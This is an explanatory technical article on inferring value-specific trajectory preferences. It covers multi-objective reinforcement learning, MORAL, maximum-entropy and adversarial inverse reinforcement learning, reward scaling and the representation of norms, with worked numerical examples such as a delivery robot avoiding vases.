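# Inferring value-specific trajectory preferences from expert demonstrations and active queries

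## What is being learned, and from what evidence

In machine learning, inferring value-specific trajectory preferences means working out how a person would rank whole courses of action when several values, such as safety and speed, are at stake. An artificial agent, such as a robot or an autonomous program, can learn this by watching experts at work and by showing people two possible courses of action and asking which they prefer. Researchers want an agent that follows the standards everyone shares but that each person can adjust where people differ.

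A delivery robot might have packages to drop off, people to help along the way, and vases in its path that break if it runs into them. One owner mostly wants the packages delivered, while another wants the robot to stop for every person it meets. Neither wants broken vases, but probably neither would think to mention them. *MORAL* (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning; Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) simulates a version of this job on a 16-by-16 grid with 12 delivery points, 12 people to help, 12 dirty tiles to clean and 8 vases. Each run lasts only 50 steps, so the robot cannot do everything and has to prioritise.

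### Rewards, returns and trade-offs

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the robot stands, which packages remain), a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The process also has a reward function r, which assigns a number to each action in each state.

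A policy is the robot's rule for acting: for every state, it gives a probability for each action. Running the policy once produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it:

R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T, a_T)

Many methods also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so that earlier ones count for more. Because chance affects which trajectory a policy produces, these methods judge the policy by its expected return, the average return over all the trajectories it might produce. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that raise a policy's expected return by trial and error.

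With several aims, the reward becomes a vector with one number per aim: deliveries made, people helped and vases left whole. Each policy then has a vector of expected returns, and two such vectors cannot always be ranked. Under the definition in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every aim and strictly better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal. There are usually many Pareto-optimal policies, and choosing among them requires judging which aims matter more.

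The common way to express that judgement is a weighted sum, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_m r_m, which multiplies the reward for each aim by a weight and adds the results. Weighting the rewards at every step and then summing gives the same total as summing first and weighting at the end, so an ordinary single-reward algorithm can do the training.

Weighted sums cannot select every Pareto-optimal policy, though. Suppose the robot has just three policies. Policy A delivers ten packages and helps nobody, B helps ten people and delivers nothing, and C delivers four packages and helps four people. None dominates another. But with weight w on deliveries and 1 − w on helping, C always scores 4, while the better of A and B always scores at least 5, so no choice of w selects C. Tossing a coin between A and B before each run would average five of each, but no single run would include both deliveries and helping,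 and the owner may want both in the same run. Peschl and colleagues call the Pareto-optimal policies that weighted sums can select the convex coverage set, and their method searches only within that set.

In the same example, moving w from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a full-time helper into a full-time courier. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) describes this as a general hazard of weighted rewards, where small adjustments to the weights can change behaviour drastically.

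An engineer often picks the weights, watches what the robot does, and adjusts them until the behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object that the engineer sees only the few combinations tried, and that this process leaves engineers with a choice that belongs to the people affected. They cite work on controlling a wet clutch, where a first study used a single reward and got acceptable results, and a later one found better controllers by comparing several ways of combining the aims.

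Their other complaint is that a single reward makes a robot's decisions hard to explain. If such a robot smashes a vase, the only explanation available is that swerving would have lowered its score by 3.451. With separate rewards, the explanation might be that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner could then argue that the robot overestimates the risk to the dog, or that a bump would hardly bother the dog.

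### What demonstrations show, and what comparisons show

All this assumes that we have rewards to weight, but it is hard to write a reward for decent behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers rewards from demonstrations, which are trajectories produced by an expert. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, which means finding rewards under which the expert's actions would have been the best ones available.

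Demonstrations are useful because they show preferences that experts would never put into words. An expert who carries packages around the vases does not state a rule about avoiding them, but all her trajectories follow it, so a reward that fits those trajectories will tend to penalise collisions. A hand-written reward of one point per package includes no such penalty.

The inference has other weaknesses. The main one, which Ng and Russell named degeneracy, is that a large set of rewards fits any given behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits all behaviour because it makes every policy equally good. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that a reward learned this way may reveal little about how the options the expert passed over rank against one another. This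 is a problem for trade-offs, because an owner may well have to choose between two imperfect runs. People's own behaviour also does not always match what they want from a system. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, point to research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves.

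Comparing two trajectories is easier than demonstrating one, because the person only has to recognise which is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that comparisons can be used to teach behaviour that people would struggle to demonstrate. Their raters were contractors without special expertise, who watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds per answer on average. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

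Each answer carries little information, at most one bit for a choice between two options, as Bıyık and colleagues note. Unlike with expert demonstrations, though, the robot can choose what it learns about. If it cannot tell whether an owner would give up two deliveries to help one person, it can show the owner a pair of trajectories that differ in just that way.

The simulated delivery job shows how demonstrations and comparisons fit together. Peschl and colleagues used two experts, one who helps people and one who cleans tiles, both of whom avoid vases. Because the experts conflict over helping and cleaning, more demonstrations would never reveal which a particular owner prefers, but comparisons can. Since the experts agree about vases, any blend of their learned rewards should penalise breakages without anyone asking about vases, though a large enough weight on deliveries can override this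 penalty. Christiano's method, which uses only comparisons, failed to learn to avoid vases in two of three tests. Peschl and colleagues suspect that its questions seldom included trajectories with few breakages.

The experts in that experiment were programs, and a formula generated the answers to the questions. Most of the evidence in the field is simulated in this way, so the results show what happens when people behave according to the model. But Christiano's raters were real people, as were the participants in two user studies that Bıyık's group ran on a robot arm.

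Real people also sometimes decline to choose. Christiano and colleagues let raters mark two clips as incomparable, then discarded those answers. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) regards that as a waste. Someone who can't choose between a fast trip and a safe one shows where two aims conflict, which is a good part of the information the robot needs.

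### Why one reward hides disagreement

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines the simpler approach of fitting one reward to everyone's pooled answers. Under the standard fitting method, the learned reward ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who needed the grant.

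In an invented example, a fifth of the students gain 1 from seeing the grant and the rest lose 0.2, so showing it is better on average by 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04. Each student compares an answer that mentions the grant with one that does not, under the usual model of noisy choice, where a parameter β sets how reliably people pick the option that suits them. At β = 5, the first group chooses the grant 99% of the time and the second group 27%. The first group's stronger need makes its answers more consistent, but not by enough to offset the second group's larger size. The grant therefore wins only 41% of all comparisons, and the fitted reward ranks it below the alternative.

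Several answers from the same person would help, but asking more students the same question once each does not. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) explains that a single fitted model treats differences between people as noise around one agreed ranking. Repeated answers from the same person are scarce. An early dataset from a public chatbot leaderboard held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

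*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the pooled reward as belonging to a "mythical" user and quantifies the possible damage. If each person answers one comparison, then for some populations every method of turning the answers into a decision falls short. At β = 5, with utilities between 0 and 1, the bound is a ratio of about 2.5 between the average utility of the best option and what the method delivers. For large β, the worst case for a single fitted reward is at least about twice the corresponding bound. An actual population may be nowhere near these worst cases, but a designer could not tell from the fitted reward whether it was.

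For the delivery robot, pooling lets the owners who supply the most answers decide for everybody how to weigh packages against people. Keeping the rewards separate preserves the owners' disagreement as different weights on the same components.

### Origins and outline of the method

Ng and Russell published the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argued that passive watching is a poor way to learn, because a person who makes coffee efficiently never shows where the spare coffee is. They modelled the task as a game in which human and robot both earn the human's reward but only the human knows what it is, so good play can include teaching and asking. In 2017 Christiano's group applied learning from comparisons to deep neural networks, with one reward model per task. MORAL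 (2022) combined demonstrations and comparisons. Its reward vector has one component per expert, plus any reward the designer writes by hand, so its weights determine whose behaviour to favour. More recent work uses one component per value. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) collect comparisons on each value separately as well as overall, then look for groups of people with similar weights.

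MORAL uses demonstrations before queries. Bıyık and colleagues argue for this order on the grounds that a demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, whereas a robot can choose a more informative question if it has already learned something. Their argument is sound for a single question, given their model of how people demonstrate. It is less secure for a long series, because picking the best next question each time does not necessarily produce the best series.

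In MORAL's version, with the preparation and the final check added, the procedure runs like this:

1. The designers decide which norms or values are at stake and collect demonstrations, recording which expert made each one.
2. Inverse reinforcement learning turns each expert's demonstrations into a separate reward function. The designers can add a hand-written reward for the main task.
3. The system starts from a probability distribution over weights that treats every allowed weighting as equally likely.
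4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy for a while on the weighted sum of the rewards, using the average weights under the current distribution.
5. From the trajectories that the policy produces, the system picks a pair whose comparison should rule out as many weightings as possible, and asks a person which is better.
6. A preference model, which gives the probability of each answer under each weighting, converts the reply into an updated distribution (the posterior). Training resumes at step 4 until the questions run out. The delivery experiment used 25.
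7. The designers check the learned weights and the robot's behaviour against what the person wants, preferably on trajectories that played no part in the learning.

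## Defining norms, values and value systems

Before collecting demonstrations or asking questions, designers must decide which values matter in the setting, what each one means there, and how a person's values combine into one ranking. Peschl and colleagues could skip most of this in MORAL because their reward components stand for experts rather than for values. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and name MORAL among those that never define value alignment. They object that this leaves readers unable to tell how the authors understood the problem.

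Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give formal definitions, starting from a list of value names. They assume someone has already drawn up the list, for instance by talking to the people affected.

### From the name of a value to a ranking of trips

A name like "efficiency" ranks nothing by itself. It acquires a meaning in a particular setting through an alignment function, which gives each option a number for how far that option promotes or demotes the value. The options might be the outcomes of government policies, but here they are trajectories. The grounding is the list of alignment functions, one for each of the m values:

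G(τ) = (A₁(τ), A₂(τ), …, A_m(τ))

A person's value system is a ranking of trajectories, with ties allowed, based on this grounding. To compute with it, one needs a formula f that combines the m scores into a single number, where a higher number always means a higher rank. Many formulas represent the same value system. For example, doubling all the weights in a weighted sum doesn't change the ranking, so researchers usually scale the weights to add up to 1.

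Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate this with a car trip. One route is short but runs through a congested city centre, and the other is a slightly slower highway that uses much less fuel. Efficiency is the negative of travel time and sustainability the negative of fuel use, so scores closer to zero are better. The traveller weights efficiency at 2 and sustainability at 1.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weighted total |
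|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The highway scores higher overall, even though efficiency counts twice as much as sustainability and the city route is more efficient. The highway scores 0.3 lower on efficiency but 0.8 higher on sustainability, so the city route would score higher overall only if efficiency counted more than 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, times as much as sustainability.

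The meaning of "counts double" also depends on the units. Suppose the efficiency scores are in hours. In minutes they become −108 and −126, and the same weights give −218 for the city and −253.2 for the highway, which reverses the choice even though nothing about the traveller has changed. The authors warn about this dependence. In their road-network experiment, they divided each kind of cost by the cost of the most expensive path, which put the values on similar scales. Without some convention like that, we can learn very little about the person from a weight of two-thirds on efficiency.

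### Adding values up along a trip

The authors define a Markov Value Decision Process to apply these definitions to step-by-step behaviour. It has the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary Markov decision process, plus the list of values and a reward vector with one component per value. In the car example, a state is a road segment, an action is the choice of the next segment at a junction, and the rewards are the negatives of the time and fuel the segment takes.

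This setup assumes that a trajectory's alignment with a value is the sum of the rewards along it. That works for time and fuel but is more awkward for a value like fairness, where helping the same neighbour for the tenth time is less fair than helping her the first time, even if the robot does the same thing. Designers can often fix this by adding a count of past visits to the state, though this makes the problem larger.

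Alignment can also be averaged over the steps of a path instead of summed, and *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir, 2025) starts from such a definition for paths of finite length. If one trip has ten segments that score −0.2 each and another has five that score −0.3 each, the totals are −2.0 and −1.5. The shorter trip therefore scores higher by sum, but the longer one scores higher by average. A sum is clearly right for fuel, but less obviously so for a value like courtesy.

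Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues further assume that f is a weighted sum with no negative weights, so a person can be indifferent to sustainability but cannot want less of it. The weighted sum also reduces the person's whole value system to one ordinary reward per step.

Their remaining assumption is that people choose according to their values, and that other considerations, such as personal needs, only break ties. This looks like the weakest of the three assumptions psychologically. If a driver takes the highway because her sister lives near one of the exits, the model will infer that she is concerned about fuel. The authors accept that people often judge by quick intuition, and they hypothesise only that such a model can reproduce the results of human judgement well enough. They have not yet tested this on people making sequences of decisions. The travellers and firefighters in their experiments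 are simulated and built to satisfy the assumptions.

### Where norms fit

A norm such as "don't break the vases" could simply join the list of values, but there are several other places to put it.

MORAL leaves norms implicit in the demonstrations, so nobody can look them up afterwards. In their paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use an existing distinction between implicit moral agents, which learn good behaviour through imitation or teaching, and explicit moral agents, whose behaviour can be evaluated in ethical terms.

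Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir define a norm explicitly, as a statement that a given action is forbidden, permitted or obligatory in a given state. They collect norms into a protocol, which assigns every action in every state a number from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (obligatory). Numbers in between mean that the action is permitted and recommended to varying degrees. A protocol has the same mathematical form as a policy, so checking whether a policy respects a norm only requires looking at one number. But each norm has to specify the state it applies to, and a robot with a camera will encounter states that nobody listed.

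Designers can also write the norm as a penalty in the reward. The robot will then break a vase whenever the extra deliveries earn more reward than the penalty removes, so the penalty has to be large enough to prevent this. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a line of work on "ethical environments", which keep the agent's individual reward separate from a normative and an evaluative reward. The designers choose the lowest weights that still guarantee ethically optimal behaviour, to disturb the agent's learning as little as possible.

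In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises its reward using only policies whose expected cost stays under a limit. If a delivery robot's limit is 0.1 broken vases per run, it cannot exceed that average, however many extra deliveries it could make by doing so. However, the robot gains nothing by breaking fewer vases than the limit allows, and since the limit applies to an average, one run in ten may still end with a broken vase.

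Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues model norms through the consequences of actions. An action that violates a norm leads to one state if someone detects and punishes it, and to another if nobody notices. Their model therefore needs no separate representation of norms, but it captures only the penalty an offender faces. Suppose speeding adds 0.3 to a driver's weighted total, a fine subtracts 2, and the police catch one speeder in ten. The expected fine is 0.2, which is less than the gain, so the model's ideal driver speeds. This may be realistic for parking rules, but the expected penalty is the wrong kind of reason to obey a norm against running people over.

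### Strict priorities

Some norms seem to call for absolute priority over any competing gain. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents against ranked norms in 98 variations on the trolley problem. Each norm has a label for a pattern of behaviour, a function that measures how far a policy shows that pattern, a flag for whether the norm prescribes or prohibits it, and a rank.

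In one of their scenarios, a trolley is heading for five people. The agent can do nothing, flip a switch so that the trolley kills three people on a side track, or push a bystander in front of it, killing the bystander but saving the five. One norm prohibits causing harm by a personal action, and another prohibits deaths in general, with deaths counted as a fraction of five. The overall score is a weighted average, with a weight of 200 for the higher-ranked norm and 1 for the lower. If the norm against personal harm ranks higher, flipping the switch scores 0.997, doing nothing 0.995 and pushing 0.004. If the order is reversed, pushing scores highest at 0.796, and flipping the switch scores 0.403.

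Weights of 200 to 1 only approximate a strict priority. Rosen and colleagues chose them so that any difference of at least 0.01 on the higher norm would outweigh everything below it, but smaller differences can be outweighed. For example, a policy with a one-in-a-thousand risk of pushing someone loses 0.2 points on the higher norm, and it can make up for that by saving slightly more than one extra life on average.

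Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, start from a strict ordering of values and design rewards that guarantee an agent will learn behaviour that follows it. The theory already appears in their workshop paper, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (2023), which proves that in any finite environment, the policies that are best under the strict ordering also score highest under some set of positive weights.

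The proof relies on a finite environment having finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest gap between the best and next-best scores on the top value. There is also a limit to how much a policy can gain on the other values by giving up that gap. If the weight on the top value is larger than the ratio of that limit to the gap, the gain can't make up for the loss. Their algorithm finds the policies that some positive weights would select, sorts them by the strict ordering, and then uses linear programming to find the smallest weights under which the first policy scores highest.

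They tested this on a simulated car that ranks safety above comfort and comfort above reaching its destination. The car earns 14 points for arriving, loses 1 for each step that doesn't reach the destination, and takes a penalty of 10 for hitting a pedestrian or driving over a bump. The best policy under this ranking scores 6 on the destination and incurs no penalties, while a policy that ignores pedestrians and bumps scores 10. The algorithm returned a weight of 1 for the destination and weights of 0.75 and 0.55 for the two values ranked above it. The lowest-ranked value therefore has the largest weight, and reading the weights as measures of importance would wrongly suggest that arriving matters more than safety. The other weights are smaller because the designers wanted the smallest weights that work, and even at 0.55 a single penalty subtracts 5.5 points, more than the 4 gained by driving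 recklessly.

The computation needed for the guarantee takes much longer as values are added. On synthetic grids with seven cells per dimension and one dimension per value, it took about 6 seconds for four values, 12 minutes for six and nearly 5 hours for seven. Almost every setup with more than seven values took over ten hours. The weights are also specific to one environment, so adding a crossing to the map could require recomputing them.

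No single set of weights can enforce a strict priority everywhere, because whatever weight safety has, some risk is small enough for a gain elsewhere to outweigh it. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) traces this to the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, which holds that if you prefer p to q and q to r, then some gamble between p and r is exactly as good to you as q. Someone who gives safety strict priority violates this axiom, because any chance of catastrophe makes a gamble worse for them than every safe alternative. Representing their preferences takes at least two numbers, a probability of staying safe and an ordinary reward, and the reward matters only when the probabilities are equal. The paper also shows that optimal policies under such priorities keep many convenient properties of the single-reward case, unlike optimal policies under constraints.

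Probably few people hold such preferences about driving. A car that followed them would take a two-hour detour to cut the risk of a crash by one in a billion. And since two real routes almost never carry exactly the same risk, comfort and fuel would rarely affect the choice. Some algorithms for strict priorities relax this by allowing each objective to fall short of its best value by an agreed amount. That seems closer to what people mean by "safety first", though someone has to choose the amount.

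### What fixed weights leave out

Weighted sums can thus reach the best policy under any strict ordering in a finite environment, but they can't always represent a preference for compromise. In the delivery robot example, no weights select (4, 4) over both (10, 0) and (0, 10). An owner who prefers the compromise still has a value system under the general definition, though not one that a weighted sum can express. Her formula might be f(x, y) = min(x, y), which scores the compromise at 4 and the other two at 0. A system that approximated her preference with equal weights would train a robot that either only delivers or only helps.

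Allowing any formula would solve this, but the result could no longer always be reduced to one reward per step. Suppose a robot earns (4, 0) in the first half of a run and (0, 4) in the second. The minimum of the totals is 4, but the minimum in each half is 0, so a robot rewarded step by step would earn nothing for a balanced run. Training would have to keep track of what the robot has done so far.

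Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues concede that a weighted sum cannot represent more complex preferences. They consider using a neural network instead but think it would seriously harm interpretability, because nobody could read off how much each value counts. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir don't commit to a formula. They assume only that people never prefer a Pareto-dominated protocol, then compute all the Pareto-optimal protocols and let the organisation's decision-makers choose one. The delivery compromise would be one of the options. This approach suits a fire department choosing one protocol better than a robot that has to adapt to each new owner.

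Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues favour a workaround that lets the weights depend on context. A driver might generally put efficiency first but switch to sustainability in densely populated areas. If the state includes the kind of area the car is in, each step still has a single reward and ordinary training still works. But two trips with the same total time and fuel can now rank differently, depending on where the car burned the fuel. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave open whether a system could learn the boundaries between contexts from behaviour.

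Designers could also write down the contexts. Engineers already specify the conditions in which an autonomous vehicle may operate, such as road types, weather and speeds, and AIhub's *Designing value aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes a proposal to add the value priorities that apply under those conditions.

A system's actions can also change people's preferences. Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023), in *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, trained a simulated traffic light to minimise the number of stops, as a stand-in for emissions. It learned to keep one road green forever. The authors argue that drivers stuck on the other road would soon care less about emissions and more about waiting. In their alternative, the light polls approaching drivers every five seconds and uses the votes to weight separately trained objectives. This did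 better overall across speeds, stops and waits. But each simulated driver had a fixed preference, and only the mix of drivers at the junction changed, so the experiment did not include the change in individual preferences that motivated it.

### One word, several meanings

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that one grounding represents everyone's understanding of the values acceptably well, and that people differ only in their weights. They note that this assumption can fail, for example when one person takes fairness to mean balanced give and take and another takes it to mean an equal distribution of the workload. They defend it by arguing that values have settled meanings in some fields, such as medicine, and that weights can be compared between people only if they apply to the same scores.

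In the route example, a traveller might care equally about efficiency and sustainability but understand sustainability in terms of the countryside that highways cut through. On her own scale, the city route scores −1.2 for sustainability and the highway −2.0. She takes the city route because it scores −3.0 overall, against −4.1 for the highway. A system using the shared, fuel-based grounding can fit her choice only by giving efficiency at least 73% of the total weight. It would wrongly infer that she cares little about sustainability, because it doesn't account for her different definition.

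In their paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give each person an individual grounding and look for the social grounding that best agrees with them all. They measure agreement by how often the social grounding ranks pairs the same way each person does on a given value. Asking about one value at a time would reveal that the traveller above understands sustainability differently, because she would call the city route more sustainable. But the method still assumes near-consensus and learns one grounding for the whole society, so if she is in a small minority, her answers will mostly count as error. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge in their work on individual agents that this assumption may not hold in multicultural societies.

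## Learning rewards that carry norms from expert demonstrations

An expert who walks around every vase is following a norm. To infer a reward from her trajectories, a method must assume something about how she chooses her actions. Ng and Russell assumed that experts act optimally, but real experts sometimes make mistakes. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) assumes only that trajectories with higher reward are more likely, and MORAL builds on this model to learn its rewards.

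### Giving every trajectory a probability

Ziebart and colleagues describe a trajectory by its features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and take its return to be a weighted sum of these counts. An agent whose average counts match the expert's therefore earns the same return as the expert, whatever the true weights are. But many different mixtures of trajectories have the same average counts. The authors pick the mixture with the greatest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one, because any other would favour some trajectories for reasons the features don't support. If every action has a certain outcome, this gives

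P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Three trips with returns of 3, 2 and 1 get probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Each extra point of return makes a trip about 2.7 times as likely.

The model compares whole trajectories. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The model gives each route a probability of one third. A model in which the driver chooses at random between equally good options at each junction would instead give the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each.

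Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. Each update changes a weight in proportion to the expert's average count for that feature minus the model's expected count. If the expert breaks 0.1 vases per run on average and the model's trajectories break two, the weight on breakages falls until the averages agree. The model can learn this norm without anyone stating it, as long as broken vases are among the features.

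Ziebart and colleagues used real behaviour, unlike most work in this field. They collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The overlap was 72.4% for the fastest route and 77.7% for the best competing inverse method.

When outcomes are uncertain, Ziebart and colleagues multiply the formula by the probabilities of the transitions along the trajectory. This approximation assumes that chance has little effect on how people behave. Gleave and Habryka (2018) explain in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a later version, maximum causal entropy, lets each action depend only on what has happened so far.

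### Training against a classifier

Computing Z by listing trajectories is hopeless for all but small problems. With nine actions and 50 steps, the delivery robot has more than 10⁴⁷ possible action sequences. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the sum by training two neural networks against each other, which also removes the need to list features. One network is a policy π. The other is a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a given step came from the expert rather than from the policy:

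D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

The learned function f becomes the reward. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the policy and collect its trajectories.
2. Adjust f so that D separates the expert's steps from the policy's steps more accurately.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with log D − log(1 − D) as its reward. This expression simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s).

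Suppose the expert, when next to a vase, steps around it 98% of the time and onto it 2% of the time, while the untrained policy steps onto it 30% of the time. If both reach this spot equally often, a well-trained discriminator gives the step onto the vase D = 0.02/(0.02 + 0.30), or about 0.06. The policy's reward is log(0.02/0.30) = −2.7 for that step and log(0.98/0.70) = 0.34 for stepping around the vase, so it learns to step around the vase more often. Once the policy matches the expert, D is one half everywhere and the reward is zero for every step.

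At that point f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which is −0.02 for stepping around the vase and −3.9 for stepping onto it, so the reward now includes the norm. But this f reflects what the expert does in each situation, which may not be what she is trying to achieve. Several of the method's problems come from this difference.

### One reward for each expert

Peschl and colleagues run this procedure separately on each expert's labelled demonstrations. With k experts they get k reward functions and k policies that imitate the experts.

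An experiment by Gleave and Habryka shows why the labels matter. They simulated three experts on a 9-by-9 grid who agreed about dirt, grass and lava but differed over gold and silver. One liked only silver, one liked only gold, and one liked both. A single reward fitted to everyone's demonstrations worked for the expert who liked both metals, but it never led to a positive return for either of the others. Fitting a reward to one expert alone took at least 50 trajectories. They then added a penalty for straying from the average of all the experts' rewards. With 1,000 trajectories from each of the other two experts, two trajectories from the third were enough for a near-optimal policy in all five runs.

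MORAL has no such penalty, so it learns to avoid vases afresh from each expert's demonstrations. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that learning a separate reward for every expert may be infeasible with large real-world datasets, and suggest looking for groups of similar behaviour instead.

### Putting the rewards on one scale

The size of the learned rewards affects how much the system infers from each answer. MORAL assumes that a person prefers run A to run B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is A's weighted return minus B's. Suppose A's return is 40 higher than B's on the helper's reward and 50 lower on the cleaner's. With weight w on the helper and 1 − w on the cleaner, d = 90w − 50.

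| Weight on the helper | Probability of choosing A, unscaled | Probability of choosing A, rewards divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.0000008 | 0.465 |
| 0.6 | 0.982 | 0.510 |

If the person chooses A, the unscaled rewards multiply the 0.6-to-0.4 odds by more than a million. If she clicked the wrong button, the system would practically rule out her true weights until she gave an equally extreme answer in the other direction. With the scaled rewards, the same answer shifts the odds by about 10%.

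Peschl and colleagues choose the divisor by measuring how well each imitating policy does on its own reward:

normalised fᵢ(s, a) = fᵢ(s, a) / |Jᵢ|

Here Jᵢ is the expected return, under fᵢ, of the policy that imitates expert i. AIRL has already produced that policy, so measuring Jᵢ takes almost no extra computation.

However, a return is a poor measure of scale. Adding the same number to the reward at every step of a fixed-length run changes J but not which policy is best. For example, if a 50-step run has J = 100 without discounting, subtracting 1.9 from the reward at every step leaves J = 5, which makes the normalised differences between runs 20 times as large. Subtracting 2 leaves J = 0, so normalising would mean dividing by zero.

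The discriminator formula gives some protection, because it compares exp(f) with a probability and so fixes the constant once training has fully succeeded. But f is then the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, so J is minus the total entropy of her choices, which is close to zero if she is very consistent. Suppose each of 50 steps is a choice between two options. J is −4.9 for an expert who takes her usual option 98% of the time, and −0.4 for one who takes it 99.9% of the time. After division, the penalty for the unusual option is 0.8 for the first expert and 17.5 for the second. The second expert's aversions count for about 22 times as much, only because she is more consistent.

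Peschl and colleagues report that their experiments needed no further scaling, but real experts may differ more in consistency than the simulated ones did. A safer divisor might be the imitating policy's return minus a random policy's return, since any added constant cancels out.

### What the weighted sum aims for

A theorem in the MORAL paper describes what an agent does when it maximises a weighted sum of such rewards. Each learned reward rᵢ defines a distribution pᵢ over trajectories through the maximum entropy formula, including the transition probabilities. This distribution is the model's description of how expert i behaves. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the agent's own distribution π(τ) is from it:

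KL(π‖pᵢ) = E_π[log π(τ) − log pᵢ(τ)]

where E_π is the average over the agent's trajectories. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same, and large if the agent often does things that expert i would almost never do.

The theorem concerns weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. It holds that the policy which maximises

E_π[Σₜ (Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ))]

also minimises Σᵢ wᵢ KL(π‖pᵢ). The −log π term is an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied.

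To prove it, write out the divergence. Both log π(τ) and log pᵢ(τ) contain the log-probabilities of the starting state and of every transition, and these cancel. This leaves

KL(π‖pᵢ) = E_π[Σₜ (log π(aₜ|sₜ) − rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ))] + log Zᵢ

Multiply by wᵢ and add over the experts. Because the weights add up to 1, the log π term appears exactly once:

Σᵢ wᵢ KL(π‖pᵢ) = E_π[Σₜ (log π(aₜ|sₜ) − Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ(sₜ, aₜ))] + Σᵢ wᵢ log Zᵢ

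The last sum does not depend on the policy, and the rest is the first objective with its sign reversed, so maximising one objective minimises the other.

If actions have deterministic outcomes, the best policy gives each trajectory a probability proportional to the weighted geometric mean of the experts' probabilities. Suppose the helper helps in 90% of runs, cleans in 9% and breaks a vase in 1%, while the cleaner helps in 9%, cleans in 90% and breaks a vase in 1%. With equal weights, the agent helps in 49% of runs, cleans in 49% and breaks a vase in 1.7%. Changing the weights shifts the agent between helping and cleaning, but the share of runs with a broken vase stays between 1% and 1.7%. This fits the finding that breakages fell in MORAL's gridworld even when a simulated person always preferred the run with more broken vases.

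The geometric mean also gives a lot of weight to one expert's strong aversion. If the helper breaks a vase in one run in a million and the cleaner in one in ten, their geometric mean is about 0.0003, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.05. This is useful when the helper knows that the vases are valuable, but less so when she is merely overcautious.

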